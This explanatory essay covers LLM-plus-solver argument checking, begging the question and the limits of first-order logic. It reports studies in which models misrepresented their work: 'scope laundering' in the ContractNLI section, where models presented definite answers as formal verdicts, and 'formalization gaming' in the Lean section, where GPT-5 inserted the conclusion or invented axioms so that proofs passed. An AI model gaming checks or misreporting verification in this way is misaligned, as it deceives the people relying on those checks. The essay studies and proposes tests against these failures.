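These figures overstate the benefit. The right answer was always "follows", so any change that makes the program give that answer more often raises the score, and longer chains give it more wording to match against the claim. The benchmarks' own premises barely helped, and the generated ones may have done better only because DeepSeek was given the claim and may have used similar words. When Feng and Hunter mixed in equal numbers of items with unhelpful premises, the best F1 scores for "follows" were 0.67 on ANLI and 0.58 on ARCT. A program that always answered "follows" would score 0.67 on either.

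*Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) used a similar method on the Microtext corpus of 112 short argumentative texts. The program had to decide whether one passage supported another, contradicted it or was unrelated. Accuracy on 420 pairs was 42.6% without added premises, about 51% with one and 55.5% with four. Guessing would give 33.3%.

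In this test, the model that wrote the premises was given the relation between the passages, either support or contradiction, and it wrote no premises for unrelated pairs. The 55.5% therefore measures how often the formulas reproduced that relation, not how well the program would do on a new text.

The generated premises can also stray from what the author meant. One text argues that landfills are bad for handling trash because they produce a lot of odor. When the model gave a single unstated premise, it was "Odor is a negative environmental impact", which the author probably believed. When it gave a longer chain, the premises were that odor indicates poor decomposition, that decomposition releases harmful gases, that these gases pollute the air, and further claims leading to damage to health and inadequate management. Someone who only dislikes the smell of landfills has made none of these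 claims.

### Asking a model about one missing link at a time

*Safin-1.5* (Zheng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a narrower task. The model translates the problem, and the solver searches for a proof. When the solver cannot prove a step, the program looks for a statement that would provide the missing link, and the model only accepts or rejects that statement.

Their example is the FOLIO problem about Harry and *Walden* that LINC got wrong. Here the translation gives each name a type, which supplies the fact that Harry is a person. But the conclusion uses the predicate SmarterThanBefore while the premises use Smarter, so the program proposes Smarter(harry) → SmarterThanBefore(harry). Two smaller models first discard candidates with unrelated meanings, and the language model then classifies the link as reasonable or not. If the link passes, the solver still has to prove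 Smarter(harry) from the premises. The program also abandons any line of proof that returns to a statement it was already trying to prove.

This prevents the model from inventing a long chain of its own, and every link it accepts appears in the proof, where a person can read it. But the proof is only as good as those links, which are small connecting conditionals that a model judged reasonable.

With this method, Safin-1.5 answered 88.7% of 204 FOLIO problems correctly, and Claude Opus 5 without a solver answered 87.7%, a difference of two problems. Across four benchmarks, Safin-1.5 scored 91.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 93.7%. If three attempts at translation produce no proof, Safin-1.5 answers by reasoning in English, so its scores include some answers that it did not prove.

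### When the solver answers "neutral"

A checker can also work without adding any premises. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, tested this on ContractNLI, a public dataset built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each item pairs a contract passage with a statement and has a label for whether the passage entails the statement, contradicts it or is neutral.

The original labels reflect how people would ordinarily interpret the contract. Wang and colleagues relabeled part of the dataset by the refutation test, which changed 89 labels to neutral and 18 from neutral to something else. The number of relabeled items is given as 400 in the study's text but adds up to 500 in its table, so either 22% or 18% of the items became neutral, depending on which total is right.

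In one of these items, the contract requires the recipient to use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The statement is that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. This follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, and the passage does not establish that it does.

Other cases are less clear. One contract covers information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded", and the statement to check is that confidential information may include information conveyed verbally. Wang and colleagues labeled this neutral too, because it assumes that speaking is a form of disclosure. Many readers would consider that part of what the words mean, not an extra assumption. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and they disagreed mostly about whether a statement was entailed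 or neutral.

Wang and colleagues then tested five models on an expanded set of 610 items. Each model classified the items directly and also translated them into formulas. The model and a solver then separately classified the items from the formulas. The last column shows how often the translation was unusable, usually because the code would not run.

| Model | Direct answer | Model using formulas | Solver using formulas | Unusable translations |
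|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Every model scored higher than the solver on the same formulas, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the models relying on assumptions that the formulas do not contain. The models were supposed to report what the solver would find, but they often gave a definite answer where the solver returned neutral. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering" because the answer looks like the result of a formal check that never took place. It occurred in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% when unusable translations are excluded.

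Part of the gap comes from unusable translations, which count as errors for the solver. On the DeepSeek translations that ran, the solver was right about 59% of the time.

The two approaches also tend to make opposite errors. When the models answered directly, they wrongly called neutral statements entailed in 12% to 30% of all items. The solver more often called entailed statements neutral, in 21.5% of items with DeepSeek's translations and 27.3% with Llama's. Because the labels were strict, the annotators thought the passage was sufficient in these cases, so the missing assumption was probably absent from the translation and not from the contract. A "neutral" verdict can therefore mean either that the contract leaves the matter open or that the translator left something out.

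A solver doesn't keep out unstated assumptions either, because the model that translates the text can write them into the formulas. One contract required each party to return all materials on request. The model's translation added permissions and a clause about obligations that survive the agreement, neither of which was in the passage.

Wang and colleagues suggest giving a lawyer a neutral verdict along with the smallest sets of extra assumptions that would change it. For the contract about permitted purposes, the lawyer would only have to decide whether the agreement states why the information was disclosed, which they could look up. But a person or model must first write the list of assumptions from which the solver chooses. If the list included the connecting conditional, the solver could always return it, and the lawyer would again have to decide whether the statement follows from the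 contract.

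## Can a proof go through and still establish nothing?

A proof shows that the conclusion is true if the premises are. It gives no reason to believe the conclusion if the premises are false, contradict one another or already contain the conclusion. Suppose a text argues that R7, a warehouse robot, is safe. A solver can prove Safe(r7) from premises with any of these faults.

| Problem | Premises |
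|---|---|
| A false premise | ∀x (Tested(x) → Safe(x)), Tested(r7) |
| Contradictory premises | Tested(r7), Prototype(r7), ∀x (Prototype(x) → ¬Tested(x)) |
| The conclusion entered as an axiom | Tested(r7), Safe(r7) |
| A conclusion that is trivial by definition | Harmless(r7), ∀x (Safe(x) ↔ Harmless(x)) |

If even one tested robot is unsafe, the premise that all tested robots are safe is false. The argument is still valid, but not sound.

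The contradictory premises imply both that R7 has been tested and that it hasn't. Since R7 has been tested, "R7 has been tested or R7 is safe" is true. But R7 has not been tested, so it must be safe. The same steps would prove that R7 is not safe, or that Leeds is in France. Anything follows from a contradiction, a principle logicians call explosion.

An axiom is a formula that a proof may use without proving it. In a formalized argument, the premises are the axioms, and a translator can add the conclusion to them. The proof is then one line long and doesn't use the fact that R7 passed a test.

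In the last set, the writer says that R7 never causes harm and concludes that it is safe. That step is questionable, because a safety inspector may also want to know what R7 does when a sensor fails. But the translator defines "safe" as "never causes harm" (↔ means "if and only if"), so the conclusion only repeats the premise.

### Do language models force proofs through?

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) measured how often models get a proof accepted by distorting the formalization, which it calls formalization gaming. The term covers any unfaithful formula that lets a proof succeed where a faithful one would not, whatever the model's reasons.

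GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were given 303 problems: 203 from FOLIO and 100 Multi-LogiEval puzzles that took three to five steps of reasoning. The models wrote axioms, a theorem and a proof for Lean, a proof assistant like Isabelle. If Lean rejected the file, the model received the error message and could try again, for up to three attempts in total. Each condition was run three times.

In one-pass generation, the model wrote the whole file at once, under one of three conditions:

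- **Baseline:** The model chose whether to prove the conclusion, disprove it or answer "Uncertain".
- **Directed:** The model had to prove a given answer or report failure. Each problem ran once with "true" as the answer and once with "false".
- **Nudged:** The prompt also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, and it left out the example of a model reporting failure.

Lean accepted 87% to 99% of the one-pass files, but this is not the share of successful proofs, because a model that answers "Uncertain" can submit axioms without a proof.

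The models usually reported failure when they should have. FOLIO labels 131 of the 203 conclusions (65%) false or uncertain, so attempts to prove those true should fail. When the prompt told the models to prove every conclusion true, GPT-5 reported failure 66% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 64%. Nudging lowered both rates only to 62%. When the models answered true or false in the baseline, they were right 94% to 98% of the time.

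Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, rated the formalization faithful in 95 of 124 wrong answers from the one-pass runs. A valid proof from faithful formulas should not reach a wrong answer, so many of those 95 cases probably reflect ambiguous sentences, faulty benchmark entries or errors by the judge. The judge found unfaithful formulas in 17 of 49 wrong answers from nudged runs and 12 of 75 from the others. The nudge may therefore have had some effect, but Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming in one-pass generation.

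### What happened when the models had to fill in a proof

In the two-stage setup, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem and left the proof blank. In a second call, it received this file and the original text, with instructions to fill in the proof without changing anything else. Lean accepted 82% to 95% of the finished files.

GPT-5 added axioms of its own in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues set aside two that involved faulty FOLIO problems and had the judge classify the other 105:

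| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| General knowledge that the text did not state | 17 |
| An invented fact | 13 |
| An axiom that made the premises contradictory | 12 |
| Another unfaithful change | 2 |
| A faithful addition | 2 |

GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mostly as a last resort. It added them on 88 problems, and on 73 of those it did so in some runs but not others. On those 73 problems, runs with an added axiom took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for runs without one.

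The setup may have encouraged this. About a third of the FOLIO conclusions are labelled "uncertain", which means that neither the conclusion nor its negation follows from the premises, yet the second prompt asked for a complete proof. The model could answer "Uncertain" afterwards but could not go back and correct its axioms, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge as a flaw in the design.

DeepSeek-R1 altered the axioms in only two runs, and its errors came earlier, in the translation. In Case 177, one premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The proof needs another premise, that whoever won the most medals in a place also won the most at the games held there. Even that is doubtful, since Tokyo has hosted the summer games twice.

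GPT-5 faithfully translated the premise as a claim about a place and the conclusion as a claim about an event. It couldn't connect them, so it added the conclusion as an axiom, but it still answered "Uncertain", which is wrong according to FOLIO's label. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated the premise as a claim about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". It answered "True", which matches the label, and the judge did not detect the mistranslation.

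In another problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" with a predicate meaning that Max adores the design, and the judge missed that too. When Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand, they found six errors it had missed and some false alarms.

This limits what the one-pass result shows. Kim and colleagues looked for gaming mainly in cases where an answer was wrong, a model proved both answers, or the second stage changed the first. An unfaithful formalization that happened to give the right answer could easily go undetected. They tested two models, both since superseded, and did not try stronger pressure than the hint.

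Mathematicians can prevent some empty proofs by settling the formal statement first. For *GenLimitLib* (2026), a library of formal proofs about language generation, the researchers wrote each theorem in Lean before any model saw it. They also privately completed a proof, so they knew one existed, and prohibited the models from adding axioms or leaving gaps. Everyday arguments rarely come with a checked formal statement to start from.

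### Five tests that a program can run

**Are the premises consistent?** If the premises contradict one another, the proof establishes nothing. To check, the program runs the solver on the premises without the conclusion. Amazon's checker returns the verdict Impossible when it finds such a contradiction. Kim and colleagues found contradictory premises in seven FOLIO problems, from two stories. In one story, James works in the lab, but he also neither works there nor has a part-time job. A faithful translation of that story is contradictory, so a contradiction doesn't show whether the writer or the translator made the mistake. Logicians overlook contradictions too. A theorem prover found one in Kurt Gödel's own axioms for an argument that God exists.

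Finding a structure that makes all the premises true proves that they are consistent, but the structure may be absurd. Rushby (2020), in *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging*, used verification software on Anselm's 11th-century argument that a being than which nothing is greater must exist in reality. For one version, Rushby's structure consists of the natural numbers, all of which exist and none of which is greater than any other. The premises are therefore consistent, but this is surely not the interpretation Anselm intended.

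The program runs the solver on each premise alone to check whether any single premise entails the conclusion. This test would catch the 59 cases in which GPT-5 added the conclusion to the premises. The model judge missed DeepSeek-R1's version of Case 177, but this test would catch it because one premise is identical to the conclusion.

To catch the definition of "safe", the program must first replace Safe with Harmless wherever it occurs. The result also depends on how the translator divides the premises. If the argument is valid, joining all its premises with "and" produces a single premise that entails the conclusion. A positive result is therefore a reason to read the premise, but it may not indicate a problem.

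The program deletes each premise in turn and reruns the solver. If the proof still works, it did not need that premise. When the conclusion is itself an axiom, this check shows that the proof does not need the evidence about R7's test. The check misses the contradictory premises, because deriving the conclusion from their contradiction requires all three. It also misses a connecting conditional, because the proof needs it.

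The program can remove a definition in the same way. In a simplified version of Anselm's argument, let G(x) mean that nothing is greater than x, and R(x) that x exists in reality. The premises are that something has property G, and that for anything that doesn't exist in reality, there is something greater. Once the second premise is rewritten as the equivalent ∀x (G(x) → R(x)), the conclusion, ∃x (G(x) ∧ R(x)), follows without the definition of G. Gaunilo, a contemporary of Anselm, used the same pattern to "prove" that a most perfect island exists.

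Rushby calls such an argument vacuous and considers this a worse defect than begging the question. That seems too harsh as a general rule, since any valid form stays valid when the subject changes. But the test does show that the definition gives the premises no support inside the proof. A defender of Anselm has to explain separately why the second premise is more believable of God than of an island.

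**Can the program also prove the opposite conclusion?** If the formulas stay the same, proving both the conclusion and its negation only shows again that the premises are contradictory. The test is more useful when a model translates the text separately for each answer, as in the directed and nudged runs, because it may change the translation to suit the answer.

Both proofs succeeded at least once for 7 to 11 FOLIO problems, depending on the model and condition. After Kim and colleagues excluded eight problems with errors in the benchmark, between zero and four remained. In Multi-LogiEval, some double proofs came from ambiguous questions. One asks, "Alex got sunburnt, then was the weather sunny?" The premises imply that the weather was sunny and that Alex did not get sunburnt, so the answer is yes if the question means "If Alex got sunburnt, was it sunny?" and no if it means "Did Alex get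 sunburnt and was it sunny?" Checking for double proofs misses a translation error that helps prove only one answer, such as the one in Case 177.

**Can each axiom be traced to a sentence?** In the two-stage setup, a program can find added axioms by comparing the two files. In the one-pass setup, a person or a model has to match each axiom with the text. Tracing axioms this way would catch invented facts, but it would also flag reasonable background knowledge the writer left unstated. It would miss mistranslations such as DeepSeek-R1's axiom about the last Olympics, which comes from the text's sentence about Tokyo.

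The argument with the false premise about tested robots passes all five tests. Only information about robots can reveal that fault.

### What is wrong with "P, therefore P"?

The argument "R7 is safe, therefore R7 is safe" is valid, and it is sound if R7 is safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* therefore treats begging the question as an epistemic fault, concerning knowledge, rather than a logical one.

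Circular arguments seldom repeat the conclusion word for word. The 19th-century logician Richard Whately gives the example of an argument that unbounded freedom of speech benefits the state because it is in the interest of the community that everyone should have unlimited liberty to express their sentiments. If the translator uses the same predicate for both phrasings, a solver finds that the premise is the conclusion. If the translator uses separate predicates, the argument becomes invalid, and a system that repairs invalid arguments may add the premise that whatever is in the community's interest benefits the state. The argument is then valid, but the repetition is harder to see.

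Philosophers disagree about what makes an argument question-begging. The simplest account looks only at form: an argument begs the question if one of its premises is identical to its conclusion. Sgaravatti (2013), in *Petitio Principii*, shows how easily someone could evade this definition. Take any unrelated claim, such as that it is raining, and argue:

1. R7 is safe or it is raining.
2. R7 is safe or it is not raining.
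3. So R7 is safe.

Suppose an argument's premises are "R7 is safe or it is raining" and "R7 is safe or it is not raining". A solver can eliminate the clauses about rain and prove that R7 is safe. The premises are consistent, neither entails the conclusion alone, the proof needs both, the opposite conclusion doesn't follow, and each premise comes straight from a sentence in the argument. Yet the argument would not normally persuade anyone who doubted that R7 is safe, because whatever the weather, one of the two premises is true only if R7 is safe.

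Rushby proposes a broader formal test, under which a premise begs the question in what he calls the strict sense if it is equivalent to the conclusion once we accept the other premises. This test does flag the argument about rain. Once we accept "R7 is safe or it is not raining", the other premise, "R7 is safe or it is raining", is equivalent to the conclusion, "R7 is safe".

Rushby's test for begging the question also flags this detective's argument: "The butler or the cook did it. The cook didn't. So the butler did." Once we accept that the cook is innocent, "the butler or the cook did it" is equivalent to the conclusion. The philosopher John Barker held that an argument begs the question only if one premise entails the conclusion, and by that standard the detective's argument does not. Rushby accepts that it does, because a reader who already believes the cook is innocent cannot believe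 the other premise without believing that the butler did it.

That doesn't settle whether the detective's argument is useful. A witness may have seen someone leave by a door to which only the butler and the cook had keys. This supports the first premise without showing which of them it was, and the cook's alibi is separate evidence. Rushby's test flags the rain argument and the detective's argument as equally suspicious, but they differ in the evidence behind their premises. Rushby says that his tests only identify candidates, and he accepts a criticism by Oppenheimer and Zalta that they don't discriminate finely enough.

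He has two further tests. A premise begs the question weakly if it becomes equivalent to the conclusion after a small, plausible addition to the other premises. It begs the question indirectly if it supplies exactly what the key step of an otherwise routine proof needs, which suggests that someone worked backwards from the conclusion. Systems such as GAAR and Safin-1.5 deliberately work backwards, looking for whatever a failed proof lacks. Readers of their output should therefore look for support for an added premise beyond the fact that the proof needs it.

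### What readers can know first, and what they already grant

A second group of accounts concerns the order in which a person can come to know an argument's claims. *Circular Arguments Analysis* (2006) finds an early version in Aristotle's *Prior Analytics*. On Sgaravatti's account, an argument is circular for someone with particular evidence if they could not have a justified belief in every premise without already having one in the conclusion. Such an argument cannot give that person a new justified belief.

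One argument for God's existence is that the Bible says God exists and everything the Bible says is true. This is circular for someone whose only reason to trust the Bible is that it is God's word, but not for someone with independent evidence that everything in it is true. The formulas are identical in both cases, so a solver cannot distinguish them.

An argument can also be circular even when no premise resembles the conclusion. Suppose someone sees Jones kick a ball between two posts, infers that he has scored a goal, and infers from this that a football match is taking place and not a film rehearsal. The kick is evidence of a goal only for someone who already believes this is a match.

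Other accounts are based on what the audience accepts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but not everyone agrees that capital punishment is murder. Someone who argues that capital punishment is wrong because it requires murdering human beings has assumed the point in dispute.

The two kinds of account can seem to conflict. Suppose a prosecutor knows that a defendant is guilty because a reliable witness said so, but the witness refuses to testify. The prosecutor instead tells the court that only one person could have hidden at the scene, and that this person was the defendant because he was there, taking up all the space. Some philosophers conclude that begging the question is not a fault in anyone's knowledge, since the prosecutor's own belief is well founded. Sgaravatti replies that the argument is circular relative to the jury's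 evidence, so the jury would be wrong to believe it.

This reply is the most useful for checking written arguments, where the reader's evidence matters more than the writer's. But it means the same text can beg the question for one reader and not another. Cummings's *Petitio Principii* goes further and argues that a circular argument can be non-fallacious when the only evidence that could confirm its conclusion has the same content as the conclusion.

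### Does every valid argument beg the question?

The premises of a valid argument seem to contain its conclusion already. John Stuart Mill made this complaint in *A System of Logic* (passage reproduced on the Logic Museum website). His example was that all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, and so Socrates is mortal. Mill argued that we cannot be sure that all men are mortal unless we are already sure that each man is, including Socrates. On his view, the real inference goes from the people who have died to everyone else. The general statement is a note recording this inference, and applying it to Socrates is just reading the note.

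In his commentary on the passage, Edward Buckner replies with the example of an examiner who has marked a set of anonymous papers. She knows that all the candidates passed, but not that Susan was a candidate. When she learns that Susan was one, she can infer that Susan passed. An older text on the Logic Museum site gives a different reply, that "all men are mortal" is a claim about a connection between being human and being mortal, not a summary of cases that somebody has checked.

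Even someone who believes all the premises may not believe the conclusion. Sgaravatti imagines a person who has believed for years that all reptiles eat meat, and who later learned, on separate occasions, that turtles are reptiles and that turtles don't eat meat. These two facts imply that not all reptiles eat meat, but he hasn't put them together. A valid argument that combines them would correct his old belief. Long proofs do the same with premises that nobody could combine at a glance.

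Mill's complaint applies to some versions of the bus argument but not others. If the claim that traffic falls in every city that expands its bus network comes from a count of all such cities, including Leeds, then the proof only repeats a result that was already in the count. If the claim instead comes from a study of other cities, and there is a good explanation of why the pattern should hold elsewhere, a reader can accept it without knowing anything about traffic in Leeds. The formulas and the five-line proof are the same in both cases.

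## Which claims does first-order logic misrepresent?

The translation errors described so far can be fixed within first-order logic, for example by writing a better formula or adding a missing premise. But first-order logic has no symbol that exactly matches "if", "would", "must", "believes" or "most". Whichever substitute the translator picks, some bad argument becomes valid or some good one becomes invalid.

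### Denying an "if"

Suppose a manager argues:

> It is false that if we retrain the spam filter, it will fail. So we will retrain it.

First-order logic can misrepresent "if" claims when they are translated with its arrow, the material conditional. Suppose someone says, "It's not true that if we retrain the filter, it will fail." The translation, ¬(Retrain → Fail), is true only if we retrain the filter and it doesn't fail, so a solver can prove that we will retrain it, which the speaker never claimed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* gives a similar example, in which someone can deny that if God exists, all criminals will go to heaven, without accepting that God exists. In first-order logic, "If A then B" also follows from "not A" alone. From "We will not retrain the filter", a solver can therefore prove that if we retrain it, the office will burn down.

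The arrow causes fewer problems inside a "for all" statement. Denying ∀x (Expanded(x) → Falls(x)) implies that some city expanded its bus network and did not see traffic fall, which is what the denial should mean. The formula covers many cities, some of which may have expanded their networks, whereas a conditional about a single decision covers only one case, in which we either retrain the filter or don't.

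*In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) attributes such results to misapplication and misreading, not to the arrow's meaning. On that view, the manager was denying only that retraining would guarantee failure. This may be a sound defence of the arrow, but ¬(Retrain → Fail) still doesn't express what the manager meant, so the translator needs a different formula.

### What would have happened

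An incident report might contain this sentence:

> If we had retrained the filter in May, it would have caught the June attack.

"If we had retrained the filter in May, it would have caught the June attack" is a counterfactual, a conditional about a hypothetical situation. In first-order logic it becomes a material conditional, which is true whenever its "if" part is false. Nobody retrained the filter in May, so the translation is true, but so is the translation of "If we had retrained the filter in May, it would have missed the June attack."

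Adding a condition to the "if" part of a counterfactual causes another error. From A → C, a solver can always derive (A ∧ B) → C. So from "if the filter had been retrained, it would have caught the attack", the solver can conclude that the filter would also have caught the attack if it had been retrained on corrupted data, which doesn't follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of a match that would have lit if struck, but not if struck in a room without oxygen.

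The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis solved this by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Some worlds are closer to the actual one because they differ from it less. For Lewis, "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true if either of these conditions holds:

- No accessible world, meaning no world that is possible in the relevant sense, makes A true.
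- Some accessible world where A and C are both true is closer than every accessible world where A is true and C is false.

Roughly, C has to be true in all the closest worlds where A is true. In the closest worlds where we retrain the filter in May, the data is ordinary and the filter catches the attack. Worlds with corrupted data are farther away, so they don't affect whether the first sentence is true.

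Stalnaker assumes that there is always exactly one closest world where A is true, unless A is impossible. This assumption can affect whether a claim is true. For example, someone might say of a fair coin that nobody flipped, "Either it would have landed heads if flipped, or it would not have landed heads if flipped." On Stalnaker's account, this is always true, because the one closest world settles the result. On Lewis's account, a heads world and a tails world can be equally close, and then neither half of the claim is true.

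On both accounts, chaining counterfactuals can also lead from true premises to a false conclusion. In Stalnaker's example, if J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI, had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist, and if he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor to his country. It doesn't follow that if he had been born a Russian, he would have been a traitor. Arguments that predict a series of consequences often rely on this kind of step.

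Some philosophers reply that these steps are valid and that the examples change the context partway through. In the filter example, it sounds wrong to say "If we had retrained it, it would have caught the attack" after saying "If we had retrained it on corrupted data, it would have missed the attack". On this view, mentioning corrupted data widens the range of possibilities under discussion, and adding a condition is valid as long as that range stays fixed.

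Either way, a checker needs to know which worlds are close or which are under discussion, and the text doesn't contain that information. Ordinary resemblance is a poor guide to closeness. Kit Fine's example is "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war." The sentence seems true, yet a world where the button short-circuits and no war follows resembles ours far more than one with a war. Lewis responded with a ranked list of what counts toward closeness, but critics have found counterexamples to his list too.

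### "May", "ought" and "then"

Suppose an argument has the premises "The filter may block the message" and "The filter may let the message through". If the translator drops "may", the premises contradict each other and a solver can prove anything from them. The translator could instead use one symbol for each whole phrase, such as MayBlock. But then nothing connects "The filter is certain to block the message" with "The filter blocks the message", so the solver rejects the valid inference from the first to the second.

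A linking premise such as CertainToBlock → Block repairs that argument. The same kind of link would be wrong for obligations, because it would turn "the firm ought to return the deposit" into a proof that the firm will return it. Even the step from "must p" to p is disputed. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarizes one account on which "must p" means only that the probability of p is close to the maximum, so p could still be false.

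Tense creates similar problems. "The server was down" and "The server is not down" are consistent, but they contradict each other if the translation drops tense. First-order "and" also doesn't express the order of events, so "She checked the backup and deleted the file" gets the same formula as "She deleted the file and checked the backup".

Temporal logics add symbols for "next", "eventually", "always" and "until". *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) translates "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room" as ◇(red_room ∧ ◇green_room), where ◇ means "eventually". The second ◇ is inside the first, so visiting the green room and then stopping in the red one doesn't satisfy the formula. But a translation into a richer logic can still lose content. This formula never mentions the box, so a robot that leaves the box behind also satisfies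 it.

### What people believe

> Ana believes that the anonymous reviewer is biased. The anonymous reviewer is Ben. So Ana believes that Ben is biased.

First-order logic can misrepresent claims about what someone believes. If Ana believes the reviewer is biased but doesn't know that Ben is the reviewer, she may not believe that Ben is biased. But in first-order logic, if two names stand for the same thing, one can replace the other in any formula, so a solver proves BelievesBiased(ana, ben) from BelievesBiased(ana, reviewer) and reviewer = ben.

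A predicate like this also can't express a difference in scope. "There is someone who Ana believes leaked the draft" means that she has a suspect, while "Ana believes that someone leaked the draft" does not. The first becomes ∃x BelievesLeaked(ana, x), but the second needs "someone" inside the belief, and an ordinary predicate takes only terms as arguments, not quantified formulas. Logics of belief add an operator, B, for "Ana believes that", so the two sentences become ∃x B Leaked(x) and B ∃x Leaked(x). The second doesn't imply the first.

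These logics usually define B using possible worlds. Ana believes p if p is true in every world compatible with her beliefs. Under this definition, she believes every logical consequence of her beliefs, which no real person does. Sgaravatti's man with conflicting beliefs about turtles is an extreme case. No world is compatible with all his beliefs, so by this definition he believes everything.

### Why "most" has no first-order formula

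> Most reviewers thought the paper was too long. Most reviewers thought it was badly written. So at least one reviewer thought both.

The argument "Most reviewers are A, and most reviewers are B, so some reviewer is both A and B" is valid if "most" means more than half, because two groups that each contain more than half of the reviewers must overlap. If the translator replaces "most" with "some", the argument becomes invalid. Replacing it with "all" makes the premises much stronger than the author's, and the argument then needs a further premise that there is at least one reviewer, because a first-order formula about "all reviewers" is true when there are none.

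No longer formula will do either. Barwise and Cooper (1981), in *Generalized quantifiers and natural language*, is the classic source for the result that first-order logic cannot define "most". The reason is that a formula with a fixed number of quantifiers can't count beyond a certain point. Suppose someone proposes a formula with three quantifiers for "Most cities that expand their bus networks see car traffic fall". Compare two structures in which every city has expanded its network:

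- Six cities, with traffic falling in three of them. "Most" is false.
- Seven cities, with traffic falling in four of them. "Most" is true.

A formula with three quantifiers can refer to at most three cities in turn. For each of the three picks, whichever city is chosen from one structure, the other has a matching city. The formula therefore has the same truth value in both structures, so it gives the wrong result for one of them. The same argument works for a formula with 100 quantifiers, using structures of 200 and 201 cities.

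A symbol for "most things" can't express the claim that most cities that expanded their networks saw traffic fall. Suppose that only two of ten cities expanded their networks and traffic fell in neither. Expanded(x) → Falls(x) is still true of the other eight, because they didn't expand, so it is true of most cities. "Most" has to compare two groups, so that the claim is true only if the cities that expanded and saw traffic fall outnumber those that expanded and didn't. Logicians call such symbols generalized quantifiers. According to Westerståhl's *Generalized Quantifiers*, Andrzej Mostowski introduced them into logic in 1957, and their first serious applications to ordinary language date from 1981. If a text lists all the cities, a solver that handles arithmetic can count them, but an essay rarely includes such a list.

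### Treating worlds and times as individuals

Defenders of first-order logic can reasonably reply that it can handle necessity, time and counterfactuals, because its variables can range over anything, including possible worlds and moments. In the standard translation, each sentence letter p becomes a predicate P of worlds, so P(w) means that p is true in world w. The accessibility relation R(w, v) means that v is possible relative to w.

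- Necessarily p: ∀v (R(w, v) → P(v))
- Possibly p: ∃v (R(w, v) ∧ P(v))

If a first-order translation quantifies over possible worlds, "The filter may block the message and may let it through" is not a contradiction, because the message is blocked in one world and let through in another. First-order logic can also express Lewis's definition of a counterfactual, with another predicate for which of two worlds is closer to a given world.

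Claims about time can be translated into first-order logic using moments instead of possible worlds. *A Hierarchy of Composition Procedures for Logic-Based Workflow Patterns* (2026) cites Kamp's theorem, which shows that temporal logic with "until" and "since" has the same expressive power as a fragment of first-order logic whose variables stand for moments in a single line. More complicated claims about time can still be translated in that setting, though the first-order formulas may have a very different structure. The paper still uses temporal logic to write specifications, then translates them for first-order provers.

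The translation needs premises about the accessibility relation. In "Necessarily p, so p", the premise is about the worlds that w can access, and the conclusion is about w itself. If w can't access itself, the premise can be true and the conclusion false, so the argument is valid only with the added premise ∀w R(w, w). Other inferences need other premises about accessibility.

| Premise about accessibility | Inference it makes valid | Where the inference is doubtful |
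|---|---|---|
| Every world accesses some world | Necessarily p, so possibly p | Obligations that conflict |
| Every world accesses itself | Necessarily p, so p | Obligation and belief |
| If w accesses v, v accesses w | p, so necessarily possibly p | Obligation |
| If w accesses v and v accesses u, w accesses u | Necessarily p, so necessarily necessarily p | Knowledge, if people can know something without knowing that they know it |

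Another hidden premise concerns what exists in each world or at each time. "Everyone now on staff will always have a security clearance, so it will always be true that everyone on staff has a clearance" can fail if the company hires someone new. Adding the premise that nobody ever joins makes the argument valid.

Ordinary writers don't state such premises, and few could say whether their notion of possibility is symmetric. But they can say whether an inference follows. For example, their answer to "If the firm ought to do this, does it follow that it will?" settles whether the second row of the table applies.

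### Running other logics inside higher-order logic

First-order logic quantifies only over individuals. Higher-order logic also quantifies over properties, sets and functions, so it can define "most". Most As are Bs if no function pairs each A that is a B with its own A that isn't.

Higher-order logic can also encode other logics. In *Quantified Multimodal Logics in Simple Type Theory*, Benzmüller and Paulson (2009) define the symbols of a modal logic (a logic with "necessarily" and "possibly") inside higher-order logic. A modal formula becomes a property of worlds. "Necessarily p" is the property a world has if p is true in every world it accesses. "Not" and "or" get similar definitions, and a formula is valid if every world has its property. Benzmüller and Paulson proved this embedding sound and complete, which means that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its higher-order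 version is valid.

The definitions are similar to the standard translation, but the prover works with them directly as formulas, and "for all" can also range over properties. A user can change the logic by adding or deleting a premise about accessibility and rerun the same prover. *Simple Type Theory as Framework for Combining Logics* (Benzmüller, 2010) applies the method to combinations of logics and to several other individual logics, including one for access control. An argument about what a manager believes an employee ought to do needs such a combination.

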